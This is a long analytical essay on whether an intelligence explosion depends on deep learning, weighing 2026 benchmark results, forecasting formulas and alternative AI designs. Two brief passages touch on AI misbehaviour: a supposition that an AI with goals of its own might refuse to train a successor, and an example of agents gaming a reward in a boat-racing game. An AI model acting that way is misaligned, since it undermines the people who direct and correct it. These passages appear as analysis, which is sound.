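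Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, puts the odds that AGI still needs one or two big ideas at about 50%, according to Transformer. He and LeCun could therefore agree that something is missing. They disagree more about whether companies can add it to their current systems or must start again with a different kind of system.

### Can AI improve a network that it can't read?

Even if deep learning produces AGI, the AGI may not improve itself in the way early theorists imagined. They expected a seed AI to read and rewrite its own program, but a deep learning model that inspected its own weights would find an enormous list of numbers, with little to indicate which ones to change. The weights don't divide neatly into parts that an engineer could replace one by one.

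A deep learning system can train a better successor without understanding its own weights. Human researchers can't read their models' weights either, so they change the training code, the data or the network's design, train a new model and see whether it is better. An AI that was as good at this work could do the same. Some people are therefore largely right that deep learning systems can't understand their own weights, but wrong to conclude that recursive self-improvement barely applies to deep learning, and that anyone who expected a very fast takeoff because of it should now expect a slower one.

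Because the weights of a neural network are opaque, improving them requires more training, which takes time and compute. AI systems may eventually understand neural networks well enough to edit the weights directly. That would make self-improvement much faster, but the systems would probably have to be very good researchers already.

Opacity also makes progress depend on testing. Engineers who understand a change can often predict what it will do, but a system that trains a network it can't interpret has to measure the result. Genewein and colleagues call this the evaluation problem. Nobody yet knows how to produce detailed feedback on general intelligence quickly and in large quantities, especially once the systems are better than the people judging them. They warn that without such feedback, self-improvement could stall or make the systems worse. The problem is less severe for improvements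 in efficiency than in judgement, because it is easy to measure things like how fast a model trains or how well it predicts text.

A system with goals of its own might also be reluctant to train a successor whose goals it couldn't inspect. That would slow the loop only if the system could refuse.

### The price of going beyond human writing

Another argument for slow self-improvement is that the necessary training data would be hard to produce. A model that learns by imitating writers imitates them more accurately as it gets bigger, but a perfect imitation of an average person is only as clever as an average person. The model may be able to extrapolate some way beyond the cleverest people in its data. To get much further, it would need a vast amount of text by cleverer minds, which only AI systems could write.

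The computation this requires grows quickly. If a system twice as capable needs twice as much text, and each page takes twice as much computation because a bigger model has to write it, then each doubling of capability requires four times as much computation as the one before. If the available computing power only doubles with each generation, every generation takes twice as long as the last. With a first generation of one year, capability doubles after 1 year and reaches 4 times its starting level after 3 years, 8 times after 7 and 16 times after 15. Capability therefore grows linearly rather than explosively.

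The result depends on the assumptions. If computing power quadrupled with each generation, every generation would take one year and growth would be exponential. A training method that needed less text would also reduce the computation needed, and humans learn from far less text, which shows that such methods are possible. It is also unclear what "twice as capable" means.

The starting point is also questionable, because predicting a text can require more knowledge than its author had. For example, to predict the results of a physics experiment before reading them, a model has to know something about physics as well as about physicists. And where a computer can check the answers, the writer of the training data doesn't have to be more capable than the model learning from it. A correct proof is good training material even if a mediocre system found it on the thousandth attempt. The cost argument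 is therefore weakest where answers are easy to check.

### The record so far

If deep learning were already stalling, progress on difficult tests should have slowed. These are the results on three of them.

| Test | Earlier result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-3 (unfamiliar puzzle environments) | 0.50% in March 2026 | 62.7% in September 2026 |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 (very hard mathematics) | About 5% in July 2025 | 97.6% in September 2026 |
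| METR's 50% time horizon | About 1 hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet | At least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview |

ARC-AGI-3 is the most relevant to the critics' arguments because it tests how efficiently a system learns to handle an environment it has never seen. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, recorded both scores in the table. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra earned the later score with the Standard harness, software that connects every model to the test in the same way. Astra scored 99.9% with a second harness, which lets it keep its internal state and manage its own context. Diario TI's *Jensen Huang afirma que Astra de OpenAI marca la llegada* explains that neither score is wrong, because the Standard harness is for comparing models and the second shows what Astra can do with more suitable software. According to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*, Astra also needed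 about half as many actions per level as people did.

Astra's weights were the same in both cases, so the gap between the two scores came from how the software handled its memory and context. Better memory outside the weights can apparently make up for much of the lack of continual learning, at least in short puzzles.

Expansión's *La AGI ha llegado* (2026) reports that OpenAI gives Astra's score on FrontierMath as 98%. The Chinese outlet QbitAI put it at 97.6% and reported that Epoch AI, which runs the test, had declared Tier 4 saturated, meaning it could no longer distinguish between the best models. The comparison with 2025 isn't exact, because Epoch AI had corrected the problems and reduced their number from 50 to 43, but those changes can't explain a rise from 5% to almost 100%.

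METR measures a task's length by how long it takes a skilled person, and a model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time. METR warned in May 2026 that its tasks could no longer reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours, so Claude Mythos Preview's true time horizon is uncertain.

These results count against the prediction that language models would stop improving by 2026, but they are much weaker evidence that the models can do research alone. A model that completes 16-hour tasks half the time reaches 80% success only on much shorter tasks. The ARC Prize Foundation says that a near-perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 doesn't prove AGI, because its environments are closed and predictable and have definite goals. Research often has none of these features. Researchers have to decide which questions are worth asking, and may not find out for months whether they chose well.

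### How the critics have answered

Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, called the model impressive and probably a genuine advance. He also claimed that it vindicated his long-held view that AI needs symbolic world models, which represent a situation explicitly with things like labels and rules. In ARC-AGI-3, Astra wrote compact notes of this kind to record the state of a puzzle and what each control did, then used them to plan its moves.

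Marcus has a point, but the result also counts against part of what sceptics expected. If a deep-learning system learned to build symbolic models through training, symbols may be necessary, but researchers wouldn't have to replace deep learning to get them. If OpenAI added a separate symbolic component, Marcus's case is much stronger. As he says, outsiders know little about how Astra works, so they can't tell which is true. At least in a small, orderly environment, the notes are also evidence against LeCun's claim that such systems can't predict the effects of their actions.

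Marcus's main concern is now robustness. He expects Astra to do best where answers are easy to verify and to have many problems with open-ended real-world tasks. When Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, declared that AGI had arrived, Marcus replied, according to Diario TI, that Astra might meet one or two of the ten criteria he had drawn up with Miles Brundage. The list is their own proposal, but it at least gives sceptics a standard chosen in advance.

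French Tech Journal's *LeCun at RAISE* reports that in July 2026 LeCun agreed that language models can pass the bar exam and write code, but called them essentially useless with real signals such as video or data from industrial sensors. As evidence, he cites the lack of household robots and of cars that can drive themselves anywhere. None of the three tests in the table measures how well models handle real signals like video or sensor data, so the recent scores don't refute his claim. But his strongest evidence concerns physical skills, which an AI that does its research inside a data centre may not need.

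## If deep learning stalls, does the argument for an explosion fail?

If deep-learning systems stop improving before they can do AI research by themselves, an explosion would need another technology. There are some reasons to expect one. AI researchers have made several large discoveries since 2010, stalled models could help them look for the next one, and its inventors would have an enormous stock of chips to run it on.

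### How long would the next paradigm take?

Scott Alexander's post on Astral Codex Ten addresses the argument that AGI is far away because it needs a new paradigm. He estimates the wait with Lindy's Law, a rule of thumb that a process we know almost nothing about should continue for about as long as it already has. The transformer was nine years old in 2026, so he expects another discovery of that size in about nine years, with a 25% chance that it comes within three. Modern deep learning was sixteen years old, so he expects another discovery of that size in about sixteen years, with a 25% chance that it comes within five.

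These numbers follow from the assumption that the present is a random moment in the gap between two discoveries. The fraction of the gap that has already passed is then equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. If t years have passed, more than x years remain only when that fraction is less than t/(t+x). The chance of waiting more than x further years is therefore t/(t+x).

This chance is one half when x = t, so the median wait is t. There is a 25% chance that the wait ends within t/3, because t/(t+x) is three quarters when x = t/3. That is three years for the transformer and a little over five for deep learning. There is also a 25% chance of waiting more than 3t, which is 27 years for the transformer and 48 for deep learning. The average wait is infinite because the probability of very long waits falls too slowly, so "about nine years" can only refer to the median.

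*The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, another post on the blog, applies the same formula to the growth of AI capabilities. It dates the trend to 2019 and gives it a 22% chance (1 − 7/9) of ending within two years. The post illustrates the rule with a geyser. A visitor should expect another eruption fairly soon if the last one was ten minutes ago, but not if it was 100,000 years ago.

The rule seems reasonable for a geyser, where everybody agrees on what an eruption is. But the forecast for AI depends almost entirely on what counts as a paradigm, and people disagree about that. The table applies the formula to four discoveries from Alexander's list.

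| Latest discovery as big as the one AGI needs | Age in 2026 | 25% chance within | 50% chance within | 75% chance within |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extended reasoning before answering (2024) | 2 years | 8 months | 2 years | 6 years |
| Transformer (2017) | 9 years | 3 years | 9 years | 27 years |
| Modern deep learning (2010) | 16 years | 5 years | 16 years | 48 years |
| Multi-layer networks (1967) | 59 years | 20 years | 59 years | 177 years |

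A sceptic who thinks AI went wrong in the 1960s can therefore use Alexander's method to reach the conclusion Alexander is arguing against. Alexander would probably reply that few sceptics think the mistake was made that early, since even Marcus expects AGI to keep some of deep learning.

The rule's record on this list is not very good either. In 1968, when multi-layer networks were a year old, it would have given an even chance of another big discovery by 1969 and only a 2% chance that the next one would take until 2010, as it did. In 2009 it would have predicted about 42 more years, and deep learning arrived the next year. Two misses don't refute a rule that gives such wide ranges, but 2026 also isn't a random moment to apply it. People are asking about the next paradigm because the last one succeeded so recently, which makes the predicted wait short. If nothing turns up by 2030, the rule's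 median date for a transformer-sized discovery will move from 2035 to 2043.

Alexander thinks Lindy's Law is, if anything, too pessimistic. Ideas may get harder to find, but fields usually add enough researchers to keep the time between advances roughly constant, and AI has added researchers unusually fast. However, he also says that AI companies won't risk a new paradigm while larger language models keep getting better. If so, most of the new researchers aren't looking for one, and we can't infer much from their number about how soon somebody will find it. A stall would give them a reason to look, which would speed up the search.

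Hassabis estimates that one or two big ideas may be missing, so AGI might need two more discoveries as big as the transformer. If researchers can't start on the second until they finish the first, and each wait separately follows the nine-year formula, there is a 25% chance of having both within about 12 years, compared with 3 years for a single discovery, and the median wait rises from 9 years to about 28. If they can look for both at once, the 25% point is 9 years and the median is about 22.

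Another discovery as big as the ones on Alexander's list might still not be enough for AGI. The list has six landmarks, and the people he is addressing think that all six together fall short. If the next one has a 50% chance of being enough, his 25% chance of such a discovery within three years becomes about a 13% chance of one that leads to AGI.

It would also take time to develop. ChatGPT came five years after the transformer, and Alexander attributes most of this delay to scaling up, which companies have now done. But his list counts tuning chatbots on human feedback as a separate landmark, and that also arrived in 2022, so developers were waiting for at least one other idea as well.

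Finally, t/(t+x) falls to zero as x grows, so the formula assumes that a successor eventually arrives. *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* contains a counterexample. Aircraft speed records rose through three or four generations of engine, each taking over when the previous one reached its limit. The last reached about 3,500 kilometres an hour, and the record has stood since because nobody wanted a faster aircraft enough to pay for one. Demand for better AI is probably much stronger, but that is an economic claim that doesn't follow from Lindy's Law.

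Alexander is right that AGI could need a new paradigm without being far away. His percentages are much weaker, because they are only estimates of when somebody will make a discovery of a certain size. For an explosion, that discovery would also have to produce AGI, and the AGI's returns to research would have to be good enough.

### Could stalled models find their own replacement?

Even if language models never become AGI, they could speed up the search for something that does. Researchers who combine neural networks with symbolic logic, for example, still have to write code and run experiments, and language models are already good at both.

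The simplest way for models to help is by doing some of the work. Suppose that coding and running experiments take up half the time in a search for a new paradigm, and that models make this half ten times as fast. The whole search then takes 55% as long, and Alexander's median of nine years becomes about five. Speeding up coding and experiments can never do more than halve the wait in this example, because the other half goes on deciding what to try and making sense of the results.

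To shorten the wait much further, models would have to contribute ideas. Byrnes doubts that language models will find the new approach he expects. Chan and colleagues report some evidence that AI systems have research judgement. In some situations, the systems are better than human experts at predicting which research ideas will work. But most AI research takes place within deep learning, and a model that can pick the better of two ordinary experiments may be unable to tell which unusual research programme deserves ten years of work.

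This argument is strongest if the stall comes late. If models had stopped improving in 2023, they would have been little help in designing a new kind of AI, while the models of late 2026 would be useful assistants throughout the search. But a model that could invent the next paradigm without help would already be doing the hardest part of AI research, and it would be odd to call that a stall. So the argument needs models that can speed up human researchers but can't replace them.

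An explosion depends on deep learning more than it first appears. Deep learning's successor could be a completely different kind of system, but if language models halved the time needed to find it, deep learning would still have greatly affected when the explosion happened.

### What the mathematical results are evidence for

The best evidence that models can produce new ideas comes from mathematics. According to Mint's *You were once smarter than AI at math. Yes, even you*, an OpenAI model scored 55% on a test of school arithmetic problems five years ago, slightly below a group of children aged 9 to 12. In May 2026 OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had disproved the Erdős unit-distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs can be exactly one unit apart for a given number of points in a plane.

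That disproof seems to have contained ideas useful for other problems. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* lists five later papers that the company says the disproof inspired, including one by Bloom, Sawin, Schildkraut and Zhelezov arguing that another well-known conjecture is false for real numbers. The same post announces ten further results by an early version of Astra. One establishes that non-sofic groups exist, which had been a central open question in group theory, a branch of algebra. OpenAI says the tokens needed to find the solutions cost roughly $2,000.

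On 6 October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by another internal model. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that they form 372 families of related results and that OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems. If each family answers one problem, the model succeeded on about 9% of them. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* says that an average result took as much computation as three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking. Dent (2026) adds in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that, by OpenAI's account, most results came from a single prompt to a single agent.

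Later that month, OpenAI announced a result that contradicts what most experts believed. The Exponential Time Hypothesis holds that any method of solving 3-SAT, a standard logic puzzle, takes time that grows exponentially with the puzzle's size. Hundreds of papers use the hypothesis to argue that other problems are hard. Enter.co's *OpenAI dice que su IA refutó la Hipótesis del Tiempo Exponencial* reports that OpenAI says its model found a faster method, which would make the hypothesis false. Anthropic also announced a refutation, according to The News International's *AI models challenge one of Computer Science’s biggest assumptions*.

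If these results hold up, they are hard to reconcile with the view that a system trained on human writing can only repeat what people already know. Most researchers who write about the Exponential Time Hypothesis treat it as true, so a model that only imitated experts would have done the same. The results are weaker evidence against the abstraction barrier, the idea that models can recombine human concepts but not form new ones. A combination of known techniques can settle an old question, and specialists would need time to determine whether a proof contains a new concept.

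Not all of the results will hold up. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that two others relied on. About 42% of the main results come with a proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the manuscripts to be correct or fixable but worries about possibly serious errors in the rest.

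Even a Lean proof leaves something for people to check. In September OpenAI published a solution to a case of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations that describe fluids. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a team led by Anders Hansen of Cambridge found that the Lean code and the accompanying paper contain different proofs. Hansen still thinks the code solves the problem. Two mathematicians who were working on Navier–Stokes also allege that OpenAI used their ideas, which OpenAI denies. If they are right, this result is much weaker evidence of originality.

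### Why a research direction is harder to check

In mathematics, a success rate of 9% is excellent, because a computer can often reject the failed attempts easily. Suppose instead that each idea for a new paradigm needs a three-month experiment, and that 9% of the model's ideas work. One success would then take about eleven experiments on average, or nearly three years if a company ran them one after another. The real success rate would probably be far lower, since people have found only a handful of paradigms in seventy years.

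Someone working on a conjecture also knows what would count as an answer, but nobody can specify in advance what a new paradigm has to do in its first year. New methods usually start out worse than mature ones, so a disappointing test doesn't show whether an idea is bad or needs more work. Neural networks, for example, disappointed people for decades.

But some paradigms are easy to recognise. The original transformer took three and a half days to train on eight chips, and it beat the best translation systems of its time. If the successor to deep learning is like that, automated researchers could try thousands of small designs and notice the one that stands out. If its advantages appear only at great scale, or only after years of interaction with the physical world, generating many ideas would help much less.

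Models may also have started to choose their own questions. Infobae reports that several mathematicians suspect the model, rather than anybody at OpenAI, thought of some of the problems, which were very specific or went against expert opinion. OpenAI did not answer when *Scientific American* asked. If the mathematicians are right, this would be better evidence for the argument than any single proof, because finding a paradigm largely means asking a question that others have overlooked. The News International reports that the computer scientist Ramamohan Paturi, one of the originators of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, still considers human creativity central to guiding research.

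Proving a theorem also doesn't automatically produce better software. OpenAI itself warns, in Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Models Produce Breakthrough Mathematical Proofs and Results*, that turning the refutation into practical algorithms will take significant further research. The mathematical results make it much more plausible that stalled models could help with the theory behind a new kind of AI, but they are weaker evidence on whether models could recognise the right theory.

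### What would a successor inherit?

Deep learning was short of computing power in its early decades, but its successor might not be. Chan and colleagues report that the leading AI companies are spending a larger share of American GDP than the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme combined. Alexander argues that if somebody invented a new paradigm in 2030, any leading company willing to bet on it could quickly supply enough compute to train a model the size of a human brain. He expects a stall to cause a few months of confusion while the companies try proposals they already have, after which progress would resume from where language models stopped, at about the same rate.

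That is optimistic, because it requires the successor to run efficiently on the same chips, and today's chips are specialised for the matrix multiplications that neural networks need. It also requires the successor to match the best language models almost at once, including all the knowledge they have absorbed from text. A system that learns in some other way might need years to catch up before it could overtake them.

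Funding might also fall before a successor to deep learning is found. AI has been through two long periods of reduced funding, known as AI winters. In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill told the British government that AI researchers had not delivered what they promised, and the government then stopped funding AI research at all but a few universities. The American military cut its funding at about the same time. The second winter began in the late 1980s, when companies lost interest in expert systems, programs that applied hand-written rules to tasks such as diagnosing faults.

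The second AI winter is a useful precedent because it also left hardware behind. Companies had bought Lisp machines, computers designed for the main AI programming language of the day. In 1987 cheaper general-purpose computers overtook them, and their market collapsed. The machines were of no use to the neural networks that eventually succeeded expert systems. Those networks did benefit from leftover hardware, but it came from another industry. AlexNet, which won an image-recognition contest in 2012, ran on two chips made for video games.

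A winter after a stall in deep learning would probably be milder than the one that followed expert systems, because language models would still write code and answer questions for paying customers, and they have far more users than expert systems ever had. But investors expect much more than today's products. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) reports that OpenAI hopes for a stock-market valuation of up to $1.4 trillion, about 4% of US GDP. Investors who paid that price for rapid progress would be unlikely to keep paying it after progress stopped.

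Chips also wear out. If they last five years and nobody replaces them, Alexander's rule gives only a 36% chance that a transformer-sized discovery arrives while today's chips still work. Power stations, chip factories and trained engineers last longer. Computing power also gets about 1.5 times cheaper each year, by the estimate Genewein and colleagues use, or 38 times cheaper over nine years. If that trend continued through an AI winter, a company could buy almost as much compute as a leading company has now with a fortieth of the budget. The inheritance is therefore most valuable if the successor comes soon, though if it comes late, cheaper new chips might make up for the loss of the old ones.

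### A successor with poor returns

None of this guarantees an explosion, because a successor to deep learning could reach AGI and then improve slowly. Its returns to research effort, r, could be below 1, and nobody can measure r in advance.

Leftover compute could even hide the problem for a while. A new method that received a thousand times more computing power in its first year would improve greatly, and observers might mistake this for the start of an explosion. But a company can scale up a method on existing chips only once. After that, the method would have to improve through research, and with r below 1 that improvement would slow down.

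The cause of the stall would also matter. If it were a shortage of human text, a successor that learned from fewer examples would avoid the problem. But deep learning might also stall because experiments have to grow along with the models, or because researchers run out of good ideas about intelligence in general. A successor could easily have the same trouble, so a stall of this kind should make people more pessimistic about all the alternatives.

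### How far should belief in an explosion fall?

A simple formula puts these pieces together:

chance of an explosion = p × a + (1 − p) × s × b

p is the chance that deep learning fully automates AI research, and a is the chance that an explosion follows if it does. If deep learning stalls, s is the chance that another technology automates AI research, and b is the chance that an explosion follows if it does.

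The inputs below are invented. Suppose that deep learning automates AI research by 2035 or never does, that a is 50%, and that b is 40%. For an explosion by 2035, let s be 25%, which is Alexander's 50% chance of a transformer-sized discovery within nine years times a 50% chance that the discovery is good enough. For an explosion at any date, let s be 90%.

| Chance that deep learning automates AI research (p) | Chance of an explosion by 2035 | Chance of an explosion ever |
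|---|---|---|
| 60% | 34% | 44% |
| 20% | 18% | 39% |
| 0% | 10% | 36% |

With these inputs, deep learning matters much more to when an explosion happens than to whether one ever does. Somebody with these beliefs who gives up on deep learning completely should lower the chance of an explosion by 2035 from 34% to 10%, but the chance of one ever happening only from 44% to 36%.

The second result assumes that a stall in deep learning is not evidence about its successor. If whatever stopped deep learning would probably hamper other methods too, b might be 20% instead of 40%. Someone who lost faith in deep learning would then lower their estimate of the chance of an explosion ever happening from 37% to 18%. A long AI winter would mainly reduce the chance of an explosion by 2035. If it cut s for 2035 from 25% to 10%, with b back at 40%, the same person's estimate for that date would fall to 4%.

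## Which other designs for AI are proposed, and could they improve themselves?

Early versions of most proposed successors to language models already exist. The proposals fall into five families: models that predict abstract states of the world, systems that learn from experience without human text, combinations of neural networks and explicit symbols, designs copied from the brain, and programs that rewrite themselves. There are no good estimates of r, the returns to research effort, for any of them, but there is some evidence about whether they need less data or compute than language models, whether they could do AI research, and how long each would take to produce a better version of itself.

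### Predicting abstract states

LeCun proposed his alternative, the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), in 2022. A model that generates video has to predict every pixel of the next frame, including the position of each leaf on a tree. JEPA predicts a compressed description of the frame, which can omit the leaves. A neural network called the encoder converts each frame into a list of numbers. A separate network, the predictor, takes the current list and an action and predicts the list for the next frame. Training brings the predicted list closer to the encoder's list for the real next frame.

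This objective has a useless solution. If the encoder converts every frame into the same list, every prediction is perfect and the model has learned nothing. Researchers call this collapse. Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026), in *LeWorldModel*, prevent it by adding a penalty to the quantity that training reduces:

loss = prediction error + λ × penalty

The prediction error is the squared distance between the predicted list and the real one. The penalty is high when the lists for different frames bunch together and low when they spread out in a bell-shaped (Gaussian) cloud. λ sets the penalty's weight. Because the future is often uncertain, *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (2026) describes how an extra input can let a JEPA model represent several possible futures without drawing any of them.

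To make a plan, the system needs a picture of the goal, which the encoder turns into another list. A search program tests many actions in the predictor, keeps those whose predicted results are closest to the goal, and tries variations on them. The robot carries out the start of the best plan, looks again and makes a new plan.

Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025), in *V-JEPA 2*, trained an encoder on more than a million hours of internet video and then a predictor on 62 hours of robot recordings. They used them to control robot arms in two laboratories where they had collected no training data. The arms picked up a cup and put it in the right place in 80% of attempts, and did the same with a box in 65%. Octo, a system that imitates recorded robot movements, managed 15% and 10%. Planning took 16 seconds per action, compared with 4 minutes for a planner that generated video. The researchers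 tested each task only ten times in each laboratory, supplied pictures of the intermediate steps, and tried several camera positions before finding one that worked.

LeWorldModel is much smaller, with 15 million weights. It trains on a single chip in a few hours and plans up to 48 times as fast as a rival that relies on a large pretrained image model. It beat the other JEPA models at pushing a block into place in a simulator but lost to them on the simplest task, moving between two rooms. It also plans only a short way ahead. Long plans are hard for all these systems because prediction errors accumulate and the number of possible plans multiplies. With ten possible actions at each step, there are ten billion ten-step plans, and a research project has far more than ten steps.

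It isn't settled that leaving out the pixels is the right choice. *From Generation to Simulation* (2026) cites a study in its favour, which found that a video model's internal states become useful for choosing actions because it is trained to predict, not to reconstruct what it saw. But some well-funded rivals still generate images. World Labs' *Atlas* (2026) describes a transformer that generates video and 3D scenes and keeps improving with more training compute. According to WAM's *MBZUAI launches open-source PAN 2 model to simulate physical events* (2026), PAN 2 predicts an internal state and then reconstructs the video, so that users can compare the prediction with what happened.

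LeCun and two colleagues worked out when a version of JEPA learns the true state of the world. Tech Times' *Yann LeCun's World Model Earns a Formal Proof* (2026) reports that the model provably recovers hidden variables, such as an object's position and speed, if those variables follow a Gaussian distribution and the training data cover the possible states evenly. In a test with a simulated robot arm, the model scored about 0.95 out of 1 at recovering the joint angles when the data covered the arm's positions evenly. When the data came from an arm that was pursuing goals, the score never exceeded 0.5. This is a problem for self-improvement because an AI working on a task mostly produces data about the few situations the task leads to.

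The evidence on how much data and compute world models need is mixed. LeWorldModel needs very little compute, but V-JEPA 2 was trained on a million hours of video. Oliver Cameron, who runs the world-model company Odyssey, told the publication Transformer that today's general world models are "sort of GPT-2 equivalents", comparing them to OpenAI's 2019 language model. They need a lot more data to get much better. First-person video of ordinary tasks is harder to get than text, and some start-ups pay people to film themselves doing laundry.

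There is no evidence yet that a JEPA model can do AI research. One that could predict the outcome of a training run in advance would be very useful, because it would save a great deal of compute. LeCun's company, AMI Labs, hopes to extend world models to cause and effect outside the physical world, but the published results concern physical objects such as robot arms and blocks.

Each round of improvement would probably take about as long as it does for a language model, since a better JEPA model needs a new training run. It would take longer if that run needs new data from real robots. Some recent models can adapt without a new training run. NYU CDS's *Ying Wang introduces world model that keeps learning after training* (2026) describes a model that responds to its own prediction errors while it plans, for example when an object is lighter than expected. Head Topics' *Counterfactual World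 Models Enable Zero-Shot Physics Inference for Robots* gives an example from another paper that LeCun co-wrote. A boat steers left across a river and lands two metres further downstream than the model predicted. To estimate where the boat would have landed if it had steered right, the system moves its prediction for that route two metres downstream. This works over short steps, and it makes the model better at crossing rivers but doesn't improve its ability to design models.

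AMI Labs raised $1.03 billion in 2026 at a valuation of $3.5 billion, according to Financial Express' *AI godfather Yann LeCun’s AMI Labs raises $1 billion funding*. LeMagIT's *Modèles monde* reports that the company had no product or research result of its own at the time. In September its head of world models said it was still in a "research and building phase", according to ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026), which summarises a TechCrunch report. The funding shows that investors are interested, but it is little evidence that the design works.

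### Learning from experience

Silver and Sutton want AI to learn by acting and seeing what happens, with no human text to imitate. Their best precedent is AlphaZero. Given a game position, its neural network produced a probability for each move and an estimate of who would win. A search program used these to look ahead along the most promising lines of play, and found better moves than the network could alone. AlphaZero played against itself using these moves, and a training program then adjusted the network to better predict the search's choices and the results of the games. The next round of search therefore started from a better network.

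AlphaZero's self-play was a real and very fast self-improvement loop, but it needed an enormous amount of experience. The system played 44 million games of chess against itself in nine hours, using 5,000 specialised chips to generate the games. This replaced human data without reducing the total amount of data needed. AlphaZero's playing strength rose steeply at first and then flattened, as one would expect from a loop that improves the weights but not the learning method, in a game with a limited amount to learn.

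AlphaZero could play so many games because it knew the rules of chess exactly and could simulate them with very little computation. AI research has no such simulator. If each trial were an experiment that took an hour, 44 million trials would take about 5,000 years on one machine, or six months on 10,000 machines. MuZero, a later DeepMind system, partly removed this difficulty by learning its own model of each game. It predicted abstract states that were good enough for planning, so it belongs to LeCun's family of designs as much as to Silver's.

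The most relevant result for an intelligence explosion comes from a 2025 paper by DeepMind researchers, including Silver. They had a program search for a better reinforcement learning rule, the formula that determines how an agent's network changes after each experience. Many agents used the rule in many simulated environments, and the program kept adjusting it so that the agents learned more. The final rule beat the best human-designed ones on a standard set of Atari games. An AI system had improved a learning algorithm with no human examples to copy, but people had set up the search and decided what to search for, which is a large part of research.

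A simulator of the tools that AI researchers use would also help. IBTimes UK's *David Li's AI Experiment Let the Model Choose What to Explore* reports that the start-up Induction Labs let a model explore a computer terminal, the window where programmers type commands. The company then trained another model to predict the terminal's responses, using only data from that exploration. The second model reportedly beat GPT-5.6 Sol on a test of terminal simulation, though no one independent appears to have confirmed this. Predicting what a command will print is also much easier than predicting whether a new training method will work.

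In 2024 Sutton and his colleagues found that ordinary deep networks gradually lose the ability to learn when trained on a long series of tasks. They fixed this by continually resetting a few of the least-used units. Sutton has also sketched a larger design, OaK, in which an agent sets itself new problems and learns from them for as long as it runs, but nobody has shown that the whole design works. Silver's company, Ineffable Intelligence, has no product yet, according to the publication Transformer.

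A system of this kind that had never read human text would have to discover programming and mathematics for itself before it could do AI research. It might eventually succeed, since both subjects have answers that a computer can check. But the reward has to match what the designers want. Transformer describes an early OpenAI experiment with a boat-racing game, in which the agents circled to collect points and never finished the race. An automated researcher that learned from a badly chosen score could similarly waste far more compute.

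### Symbols and programs

A neurosymbolic system combines a neural network with a program that uses explicit symbols, such as rules and equations, which a computer can reason with exactly. Marcus favours this combination, though he has mostly argued for such systems rather than built them.

Google DeepMind's AlphaGeometry (2024) combined a symbolic deduction program with a small language model. The symbolic part deduced everything it could from the facts given in a geometry problem. If that didn't produce a proof, the language model suggested an addition to the diagram, such as the midpoint of a line, and the deduction started again. AlphaGeometry solved 25 of 30 olympiad problems, while the previous best program had solved 10. It learned from 100 million examples that its makers had generated with the symbolic part, so it needed no human proofs.

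Program synthesis is a related approach, in which a computer searches for a program that fits some examples. Suppose a program has ten steps and each step can be any of 50 operations. There are nearly 100 quadrillion such programs (50^10), far too many to try. If a neural network can narrow each step to three likely operations, only 59,049 remain (3^10). A few examples may be enough to identify the correct program, because each example rules out most of the wrong ones. This is why Chollet likes the approach. He argued in 2017 that an intelligence explosion was implausible, but in 2025 he co-founded Ndea, a company that aims to build AGI through program synthesis guided by deep learning. So far, little public evidence shows how well Ndea's system works.

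These systems can improve themselves by adding to their own set of operations. DreamCoder, a research program from 2021, looked for pieces that its finished programs had in common and made them new operations, which shortened later programs. Suppose a system starts with 50 operations, and adding ten more reduces a ten-step program to four steps. An unguided search then has to consider 60^4 possibilities, or about 13 million, instead of 50^10, or about 10^17. Each round of improvement can be quick because it doesn't require an expensive training run. But every new operation also adds a choice at every step of later searches, which limits the gains.

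AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in 2025, is the best evidence that program search can contribute to AI research. Its language models propose changes to a piece of code, an automatic test scores each version, and the best versions become the starting point for more changes. AlphaEvolve found a faster way to do one of the calculations used in training Gemini, the family of models that AlphaEvolve runs on, which cut Gemini's training time by 1%. This completed a loop of self-improvement, but a very weak one. Doubling the speed of training would take about 70 such gains, and that many may not exist.

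Some people hope that symbols will allow AI to form entirely new concepts. Yuan Cao, a former DeepMind scientist, told Transformer that a language model is like a net that always has holes, however tightly it's woven. His company, Unreasonable Labs, combines language models with a graph of concepts that can change after training. It says its system designed a strong, light and flexible sheet modelled on butterfly wings. But Transformer's journalists got something similar from Claude Opus 4.8, and scientists had been publishing papers on such structures for decades. The design therefore isn't good evidence that the graph adds anything.

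### Copying the brain

The brain learns from much less data than a language model and runs on about 20 watts, so some researchers want to copy how it works, though they disagree about what to copy. Jeff Hawkins, who founded the company Numenta, thinks the layout of the cortex, the brain's outer layer, is what matters. The cortex contains many thousands of similar columns of cells. In his theory, each column learns its own models of objects by combining what it senses with where it is sensing, and the columns then vote on what the object is.

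The Thousand Brains Project, a non-profit that grew out of Numenta, is building AI based on this theory. Its system, Monty, learns objects by moving a sensor over them, without deep learning. It can recognise dozens of household objects in a simulator after very little training. That supports the claim about data, but recognising objects is much easier than designing a learning algorithm.

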